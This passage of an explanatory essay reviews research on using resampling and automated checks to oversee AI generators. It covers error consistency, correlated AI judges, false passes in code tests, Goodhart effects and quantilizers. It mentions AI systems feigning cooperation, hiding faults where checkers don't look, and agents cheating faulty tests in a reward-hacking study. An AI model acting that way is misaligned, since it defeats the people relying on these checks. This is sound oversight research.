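One of the researchers conceded that the name "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researchers hadn't studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. Whether they fit together is more relevant to an operator worried about a hidden goal, because the steps of a harmful plan could fit together in one run even if the next run had a different plan.

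Sohl-Dickstein agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. He apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which the team had written hastily and which he called sloppy in parts. The revised post changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" and added an item explaining that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers. But *The Hot Mess of AI* still predicts industrial accidents and less consistent pursuit of wrong goals in the abstract listed by ICLR, a machine learning conference.

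Sohl-Dickstein maintained that a model with tiny bias would leave us in a much better position, because it probably wouldn't pursue the same wrong goal from one occasion to the next. He also rejected the charge that the paper ignores systems that only pretend to be cooperative. Such a system would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, which counts as bias under the formula.

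That answer works only if the tests include the cases where the system acts against its developers. If a system behaves well in every test, the measured bias will not include any later misbehavior.

A commenter who defended the research made a more modest claim for it. A very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach that goal and would take it every time, so its failures should look alike. Finding that a model's failures vary is therefore some evidence that it isn't such a system. The commenter didn't know how strong this evidence was, and it can't be very strong evidence about models that don't exist yet.

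*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) warns organisations against relying on consistency as a sign of safety, because a model's answers can stay consistent and pass every routine validation while gradually becoming less accurate. Kinne has founded a business to detect this kind of drift, and the article gives no measurements of how common it is in language models. But Kinne is right that consistency checks can miss it, since bias is the distance from the right answer and nobody can calculate it where the right answer is unknown.

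### Errors that come back on every draw

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested are now old, and other studies have mostly measured slightly different things. Several of them directly measured how often the same wrong answer recurs.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of nine sizes short questions about science and trivia, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or even slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models' errors on easy questions are less incoherent.

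Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect automatically. One common method samples several answers to the same question and treats differences in meaning as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues tested this method with Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. It rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

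Asking a different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A detector that also used the internal activity of a second model caught more of these errors. An operator could draw some candidate outputs from another company's model. But Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models increasingly made the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so this remedy may become less effective.

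Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with themselves, because their users can switch the reasoning off without changing anything else about the model. Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would match. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them are the particular answer a, this chance is

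C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. If five answers are wrong and four of those are the same, C = (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

Althoubi tested two model sizes on five sets of problems, with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. On one set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

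This result and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be true, although they seem opposed. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off and compared only the wrong answers, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning and counted all the answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, half of the time and the wrong answer, B, the other half. Its wrong answers always match, so C is 1, yet half of its error is variance. Althoubi also cites an experiment in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers spread out again.

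Agreement between a model's repeated answers to a question can therefore be misleading. Althoubi reports that Ding tested GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions and found that even when more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The data came from students' coursework and didn't record the exact version of the model, so the figure is rough.

Repeated errors are common in programming too. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) counted how often a failed answer showed the same error as an earlier failure on the same problem. Repeats made up 61.8% of one set of 2,480 failures on a programming benchmark and 40.5% of another set of 2,452. So even where many errors vary, a large share of the answers an operator draws may repeat earlier mistakes.

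### Agents that wander off and agents that take the wrong road

Long tasks give the best support for the hot mess theory. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied repeated runs of agents from 11 families of frontier models. Successful runs of a task tended to use tools in a similar way. When an agent only sometimes succeeded at a task, its failures often came from gradually moving away from that approach, not from one early mistake. Agents that always failed a task tended to take the same wrong approach each time.

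Rerunning an agent can help if its errors vary from run to run, but not if it makes the same error every time. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that even the errors that vary have at least three different mechanisms, which need different remedies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the consistency of an agent's results from the consistency of the steps it takes to reach them. An agent might edit different files in a different order on every run and still leave the same bug in place, so its runs would look varied but rerunning it wouldn't fix the bug.

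Operators can also accidentally turn random errors into consistent ones. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* points out that a vaguer prompt sometimes makes a model more stable, because the model falls back on a generic response, which can be wrong every time. An engineer who asks for "a good valve" might get fifty similar valves, none suitable for high temperatures, while a detailed specification would have produced more variation and a few designs that worked.

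### Variation is not the same as detection

These results partly support the view that a generator without goals can be steered safely. The second premise of that view was that errors differ from draw to draw, and much of the error does vary on long and difficult tasks, where a reliable method would be most valuable. This variation also makes it less likely that the models in these tests failed because they were steadily pursuing some other aim. But a substantial number of errors do repeat across draws, particularly on short factual questions, and nobody has measured what proportion repeat in open-ended work such as designing valves.

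Even when a model's errors vary, resampling may only replace one error with another. Suppose a model gives a different wrong answer to a certain question every time. Its error-incoherence on that question could be almost 0.5 by the formula used for the table, but an operator would never get the right answer by resampling.

Variation does not make an error easier to notice, either. In one respect, a consistent error is easier to deal with. An engineer who learns that a generator always fails to account for heat can check every design for that fault, or stop using the generator for hot valves. If the faults keep changing, the engineer has to check for all of them.

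A check can miss a fault whether or not the generator tends to repeat it. Even if only one of fifty valves has an alloy that expands more than its housing, the engineer could still choose that one.

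## How much rejection achieves when the check makes mistakes

An engineer who rejects nearly every bad valve design can still end up building a bad one. If good designs are rare, the small share of bad designs that passes the check can outnumber all the good ones. How often the engineer ends up with a bad design depends on three numbers, which the engineer can estimate by trying the check on designs of known quality.

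### The chance that an accepted output is good

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are good, t the rate at which good outputs pass the check, and f the rate at which bad ones pass. Suppose one valve design in a hundred is good (p = 0.01), and the engineer's check passes 95% of good designs (t = 0.95) and 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 designs, 100 are good, and 95 of those pass. The other 9,900 are bad, and 495 of those pass. Only 95 of the 590 accepted designs, about 16%, are good.

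In general, a share pt of all outputs is good and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and passes. The chance that an accepted output is good is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an output is good are p / (1 − p) before the check, and passing the check multiplies them by t / f. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, that factor is 19. A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 19 again, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

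| Share of outputs that are good | Accepted outputs that are good, one check | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% |

A second check adds nothing if it has the same blind spots as the first. Every design that passes the first check then also passes the second, and the middle row stays at 16%. If the blind spots only partly overlap, so that half rather than 5% of the bad designs that fooled the first engineer also fool the second, the middle row rises only to about 27%.

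The generator's goals matter here mainly because they can change f, the share of bad designs that pass. A generator working against the engineer would try to put faults where the engineer doesn't look. If that made half of its bad designs pass instead of 5%, the figure in the top row for one check would fall from 68% to 17%. An operator therefore gains something from a generator without goals, but the low figures further down the table come from ordinary mistakes by a fairly accurate check.

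### What happens when the operator keeps drawing

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for an operator who draws N outputs and uses one that passes. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that a single draw passes. The operator ends up with a good output with probability

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Only the second part, the chance that something passes, depends on N. In the engineer's case, with one good design in a hundred, s is 5.9%. After ten draws, the engineer has a 7% chance of having accepted a good design, a 38% chance of having accepted a bad one, and a 54% chance of having nothing. After a hundred draws, something has almost certainly passed, and the chance of having accepted a good design has risen to 16% and a bad one to 84%.

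Most bad designs are merely useless, so an operator who cares about safety may want to know how many accepted designs are dangerous. Suppose one design in 1,000 is dangerous and the check misses dangerous faults as often as other faults, 5% of the time. If the engineer keeps drawing designs until one passes, the accepted design is dangerous about once in 1,200 times, which is hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 for an unchecked design. The improvement is small because the check rejects 95% of the dangerous designs but almost as large a share of all the others.

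Rejection reduces the danger much more when most outputs are good. If 90% of designs were good and one in 1,000 was still dangerous, about one in 17,000 of the designs that passed the same check would be dangerous. With the original mix of designs, an engineer who drew once and gave up if the check rejected the design would also be much safer, with a one in 20,000 chance of getting a dangerous valve, but would usually have no valve.

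### Code that passes its tests

Programming is convenient for measuring false acceptances, because researchers can use a project's ordinary tests as the check and a much larger set as the truth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did this with two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Other researchers had written fuller tests for both, known as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task, Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 solutions per model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then ran the fuller tests on the solutions that passed the ordinary ones.

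The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong. For some of the weaker models, accepted solutions were right less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

In one HumanEval task, the program must return only the positive numbers from a list. A model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed when the list was empty. A hurried programmer makes mistakes like these, and neither looks like an attempt to fool the tests.

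Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts an operator should allow before giving up. They counted a correct solution as a gain of 1, no solution as 0, and a wrong solution that passed the check as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing as free. With a loss of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. If the loss was large enough, the best number was zero.

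The zero follows from the acceptance formula. If an accepted output is good with probability q and a mistake costs c times what a success gains, using the output pays on average only if

q > c / (1 + c).

If the harm from a bad output is four times the benefit from a good one (c = 4), at least 80% of accepted outputs must be good for them to be worth using. An engineer whose accepted valve designs are good 16% of the time should use them only if the harm from a bad valve is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a good one.

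The tenth attempt at a task is likely to be worse than the first, even though the model doesn't remember its failures, because tasks differ in difficulty. A long run of rejections is a sign that the task is hard and that whatever finally passes is probably bad. Suppose half of an engineer's jobs are easy and half are hard, and the model's designs are good half the time on easy jobs and one time in 1,000 on hard ones. With one attempt per job, most of the designs that pass are for easy jobs, and about 86% of all accepted designs are good. With up to fifty attempts per job, nearly all the hard jobs also get an accepted design, almost always a bad one, and the figure falls to about 50%. If the harm from a bad valve equals the benefit from a good one, the best policy is to stop after four attempts.

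For some model families, including Code Llama, accepted solutions got worse much more slowly as the number of attempts grew, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. The models they tested, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are old, and today's models would solve most of these short tasks on the first attempt. But the formula doesn't depend on the model. Better models raise p on a given task, and people then give them harder tasks.

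Better models can also raise f. Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval solutions and found that 1.5% of the *wrong* solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because they measured the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. If all correct solutions pass, 12% of accepted solutions are wrong for a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, compared with only 5% for a strong model with p = 0.85 and f = 0.31.

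The advantage disappears if the strong model works on a task so hard that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If its wrong answers still passed 31% of the time, only 3% of the accepted answers would be good. Nobody has shown that f stays that high on much harder tasks, but an operator who moves to a better generator can't assume that the old check is still as accurate.

### Code that passes its tests but fails human review

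More tests can't fully replace human judgement, because a program can pass its tests and still be one nobody should use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 fixes that AI agents had written for real bugs from SWE-bench. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

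Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. When METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that 68% baseline, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests.

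Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other parts of the program. Others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which is rarely dangerous. The agents also couldn't respond to comments, as a human programmer would, so many of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of work. The result is a better measure of how incomplete the tests are than of how harmful the accepted code would be.

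Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers and AI agents examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, and concluded that about 30% of them were broken. Human reviewers judged that for 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The AI agents put this figure at 4.1%. Other tests rejected correct programs for not matching details missing from the instructions. An operator can make up for overly strict tests by drawing more solutions, but this doesn't stop lenient tests from accepting incorrect ones.

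### A stricter check in exchange for more draws

So far t and f have been fixed, but many checks give a score, and the operator sets the threshold an output must reach to pass. A stricter threshold rejects more bad outputs but also more good ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, study how this choice affects accuracy using the check's ROC curve, which plots t against f for every possible threshold. A threshold that passes every output is at the top right of the curve, and one that passes hardly any is near the bottom left.

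As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the slope of the curve at the bottom left. If r is that slope, the limit is

rp / (rp + 1 − p).

This is the acceptance formula again, with r in place of t / f. Suppose the engineer makes the check so strict that it passes only 5% of good designs and one bad design in 20,000. The ratio of t to f is now 1,000 instead of 19. With one good design in a hundred, about 91% of accepted designs are good, but the engineer has to draw about 1,800 designs on average to get one that passes. Extra draws are therefore useful if they let the operator be more selective. If the ratio stayed at 19 however strict the check became, the extra draws would not make accepted designs any more likely to be good.

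Without further information about the check, an operator can't tell from a few draws which of these will happen. Dorner and colleagues prove that two checks can perform identically at lenient thresholds, but that as the threshold gets stricter, one can approach perfect accuracy while the other gets everything wrong because it gives its highest scores to bad outputs.

Their experiments showed a mild version of this. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics questions, and two larger ones, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, scored the answers. The two checkers were equally useful with few draws per question, but their usefulness differed noticeably with more draws. On individual questions, the theory predicted the measured accuracy closely.

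Iyengar tested a scoring system that combined the ratings of many AI checkers, and found that choosing the highest-scoring answer worked better than using AI judges' verdicts on one set of questions but worse on another. On 500 mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer that AI judges had accepted. On the GPQA science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for an answer chosen using a single judge's verdict.

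A strict check is even riskier when it is used on unfinished work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested automatic checks that pruned partial solutions and continued only the promising ones, much as a Loom user prunes branches. This worked better than plain repeated sampling with few samples but worse with many, because the checks sometimes pruned every path that led to a right answer. The problem was worse on hard and unfamiliar questions.

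### Spending more effort on each check

The most encouraging results come from keeping the same generator and putting much more work into checking. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 answers to each question and then check its own answers. The model checked each answer 50 separate times, each time rewriting the answer as a formal argument with theorems and proofs and then looking for errors. When the best answers had nearly equal scores, the model compared each pair 100 times, looking at the points where they disagreed.

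These are the numbers of questions it got right:

| Set of questions | One answer | Most common of 200 answers | Best answer after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME question, only one of 200 answers was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong number. The checks scored the correct answer at 98% and the common wrong one at 36%, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one. So an AI system can sometimes pick out a single good output among 200 without outside help.

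Zhao and colleagues also found that the model chose correctly more often as the number of answers grew, although they had expected more answers to make choosing harder. They looked only at questions for which the model had produced at least one correct answer, and they held the number of checks per answer constant. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer that is also carefully argued, and a careful argument is easier to confirm. This doesn't contradict the acceptance formula, because the model used the answer with the highest score out of 200 rather than the first one that passed. Choosing the highest score has a similar effect to setting a very strict threshold.

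In a separate test of the checks, the model accepted 17% of wrong MATH answers and rejected 14% of right ones. On AIME questions from the previous year, both rates were 7%. Without the instruction to rewrite answers first, the AIME rates rose to 12% and 11%. The full procedure cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time, though using a cheaper model for the checks and screening out weak answers early reduced that to about $12. The results in the table come from a single run and include only 15 AIME questions.

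Models were much worse at checking without guidance. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of right and wrong answers from their experiments and asked other models to judge them. GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong answers as wrong, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 69%. Newer models and checking procedures are better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that AI checkers improve when they use finer scores, repeat their evaluations and judge each criterion separately, and that this helps them choose better candidates in long tasks such as writing software and controlling robots.

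These gains come mostly from problems with a definite right answer, where a patient reader can find the mistake in the text. Reading a valve design 50 times may not reveal a fault that the text doesn't mention, such as the alloy's expansion.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Repeating a check helps only if its mistakes vary from one run to the next. Even then, taking a majority vote makes the judge's more common verdict even more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. Suppose an AI judge accepts a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the operator runs the judge nine times, with independent results, and follows the majority, the answer passes only about 10% of the time. But if the judge accepts the answer 70% of the time, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time.

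Iyengar measured both effects with eight AI judges and answers from a Llama model. Each call went to a judge chosen at random, and the operator used either one call or the majority verdict of nine. On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidate answers per question, the final success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. On the 500 mathematics problems, the extra calls did not help. They raised the acceptance rate from 93% to 96% for right answers, but also from 51% to 53% for wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to those problems were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

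An operator might hope that a judge from another company would notice different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated how different such judges really are. They started from an existing measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap,

k = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5. The refined version that Goel and colleagues used also takes into account whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

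Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41%.

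Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people come to rely on them more. The study doesn't establish what causes this correlation. The researchers also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how models judge longer work.

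More recent measurements put a number on the loss. If k now stands for the number of judges and ρ for the average correlation between their errors, a panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent ones. On 5.1% of the items, 51 in all, every one of the nine was wrong. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on less than one item. About half of these shared mistakes were of one kind, in which the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there. By the formula, no number of extra judges with the same correlation could bring the panel's worth above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

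*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure for another panel, whose ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, so even when all ten agreed, an operator had only about that much independent evidence. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't get rid of the shared errors.

### How accurate a check on hard plans would have to be

An operator can also use the acceptance formula to work out how accurate a check must be. In the argument about plans to cure cancer, one working plan in 1,024 respected human interests. If a check passed 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, only about 2% of the plans it accepted would be good. For 90% of accepted plans to be good, the check could pass only about one bad plan in 10,000. Even then, each accepted plan would carry a one in ten chance of disaster, which few people would consider safe.

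In theory, four independent checks with 5% error rates would be more than enough, and about 99% of accepted plans would be good. But the panels of AI judges show how hard it is to get four independent checks by adding models. Checks of different kinds are more likely to fail independently. For example, an engineer who reads a valve design, calculates the stresses and heats a prototype has three chances to find a fault.

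A plan that people can only read offers fewer such opportunities, and more computing power may not make up for that. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters outside a model can't reliably block all harmful prompts and outputs. A proof checker avoids the problem because f is practically zero for the theorem as stated, so even one good proof in a million attempts is enough. For most other work, the operator needs a generator whose outputs are already mostly good, or a way to test them where failure does little harm.

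## Outputs that pass because they were selected to pass

An engineer who scores 1,000 valve designs and builds the one with the highest score will probably get a good valve. Its score will probably also be too high, because an error in a design's favour helps to put it at the top. This happens even if the generator doesn't aim at weak points in the scoring, because choosing the highest score is enough to find them.

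What happens to the other 999 designs also matters. If the engineer throws them away, the generator doesn't change. But if other AI agents can read them, or a developer trains a model on the check's verdicts, the same weak points can affect later outputs.

### The best score is partly luck

Suppose the check gives each design its true quality plus an error:

score = true quality + error.

Suppose a design's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of ten designs then has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true quality of about 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs, these figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. In both cases, error makes up half of the expected score.

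Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to *best-of-n selection*, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

How much of a high score is real depends on how widely quality and error vary. With normal distributions, the real share is

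variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the winning score would be true quality.

Errors like these are fairly manageable, because drawing more designs still gives a better valve and an engineer who knows the formula can discount the score. But an engineer who needs a quality of 4, sees a score of 4.6 and doesn't discount it will probably build a valve that falls short.

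### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose the check is a computer simulation that measures quality exactly, except that a gap in the drawing makes the simulation report no stress. One design in 1,000 has such a gap and gets the top score, whatever its quality. If the batch contains one of these designs, the engineer builds it.

| Designs drawn | Chance that none has a gap | Average true quality of the chosen design |
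|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0 |

More draws improve the chosen valve up to a point. After that, they mostly turn up designs that do well in the simulation only because of its errors. With 10,000 draws, the engineer gets a valve no better than one picked at random, despite all the checking.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about this. Suppose the error in the score is independent of quality and *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then as the operator raises the score an output must reach, the average quality of accepted outputs eventually returns to the average of all outputs. Nearly all of the excess score is then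 error. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs keeps rising as the operator raises the threshold.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into this paper, explains why the tail matters. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above. Extreme values are so rare that a very high score usually combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones, so if the error has the heavier tail, the top-scoring output usually scores high because of a single enormous error.

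A reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. One of the researchers replied that with a very capable system, an unselected output might be disastrous. The result means that even a very demanding check can give no protection to an operator who relies on rejection.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in one kind of real check, *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. They had a Llama model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with a reward model called Starling 7B. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors have light tails. They also searched directly for texts with very high scores, but the ones they found scored only slightly higher, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce them.

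That is reassuring only if errors are independent of quality, and the researchers think they probably aren't. The post gives an example of a check that scores unusually good and unusually bad designs exactly right, and makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on designs within one standard deviation of the average. This check is more accurate than one that makes such errors on every design, but it is worse for selection. Only about one design in a billion truly deserves a score of 6, while about one in 800 is an ordinary design that reaches 6 by luck. An engineer who insists on a score of 6 will therefore build an ordinary valve almost every time.

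Another reader doubted that the model applies to the cases people worry about most. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reader didn't expect such mistakes to behave anything like random noise. A generator without goals would not design such manipulation on purpose, but it might imitate an author who would.

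### How over-optimisation looks in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called it over-optimisation, because the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgments. Then they chose outputs using a small model's score and checked how the large model scored them.

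As n grew, the winners' true score first rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the chosen outputs from ordinary ones. α describes how much quality selection gains at first, and β how quickly the check's errors reduce that gain. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and drops to about 0.66 by n = 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

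Reward models resisted over-optimisation better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one but didn't lead to more over-optimisation. This is mildly encouraging for operators who plan to upgrade their generator, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

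Training a check on more data improves it slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true quality that selection could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, that square root rises by only about 40%.

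Gao and colleagues describe four ways selection on a score can go wrong. The score may contain random noise. It may work on familiar outputs but fail on unusual ones, as when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and rewards absurdly long ones. It may depend on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Or the generator may deliberately manipulate the score. Only the last requires a generator with an aim, and the researchers didn't think their models were capable of it. They attributed the fall in quality mostly to the second problem, failure on unusual outputs. They warned that their formulas might stop working once models can manipulate the score.

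### Limits on how hard to select

The simplest remedy is to stop drawing outputs before their true quality starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of a best-of-n choice either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction once. The usual worry is that quality rises and then falls, but it can also fall and then rise. Because there is at most one turning point, an operator can search for it, and the researchers provide a method for this called HedgeTune. It needs a set of outputs for which the operator knows both the score and the true quality. For valves, the engineer would have to build and test some designs first.

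An operator can also use *soft best-of-n*, in which the software picks one of the n outputs at random, giving higher-scoring outputs a better chance. A setting controls how strongly the choice favours high scores, from treating every output equally to always picking the top one, as in ordinary best-of-n.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops a more cautious selection rule that is pessimistic where the score is uncertain. It proves that the rule's results don't get worse with more draws, whereas those of ordinary best-of-n do once n is large enough. On school mathematics questions, ordinary best-of-n first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while accuracy under the cautious rule never fell. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a simple variant of best-of-n also avoids the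 problem when the aim is to maximize wins in one-to-one comparisons.

None of these rules can add information that the check doesn't have. Huang and colleagues show that for any selection method there are cases in which its result falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

Here ε² is the check's average squared error, and C measures how rarely the generator produces the outputs an ideal selector would choose. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, the check's typical error is 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall can be 0.25. So a check that is accurate on ordinary outputs may be inadequate for finding rare ones.

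Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2016, limits selection by ranking the generator's outputs by score and picking one at random from the top share q, rather than taking the best. This makes any particular output at most 1/q times as likely as it was in a single unselected draw. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, and the limit is 100 times. If one unselected output in a million is disastrous, this quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times, even if the check gives every disaster a perfect score.

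Resampling until an output passes has the same guarantee, with q equal to the share of outputs that pass. The engineer's check passes 5.9% of designs, so if one design in 1,000 is dangerous, at most about one accepted design in 59 would be dangerous, even if every dangerous design passed. Similarly, best-of-n can make a bad output at most n times as likely.

The guarantee depends on how often the generator produces disasters before selection. A generator without goals has an advantage here. If nothing in it works towards harm, its harmful outputs may well be rare, and moderate selection can't make them common. A generator that was trying to cause harm could produce harmful outputs far more often.

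The guarantee is weakest for the tasks people most want help with. If only one plan in a million would cure cancer, selecting such plans takes a q of about one in a million, and the limit then allows any disaster with a base rate of one in a million or more to become certain. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes much the same point about a 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which also bounds the damage by limiting how far the chosen outputs can move from ordinary ones. The commenter expects this to be useful mainly when the original system is already capable.

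### Rejected outputs that stay in view

So far, we have assumed that nobody uses the rejected outputs. But in a team of AI agents, they often remain in a shared file or chat that other agents read.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in all. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents from writing code to fit particular tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

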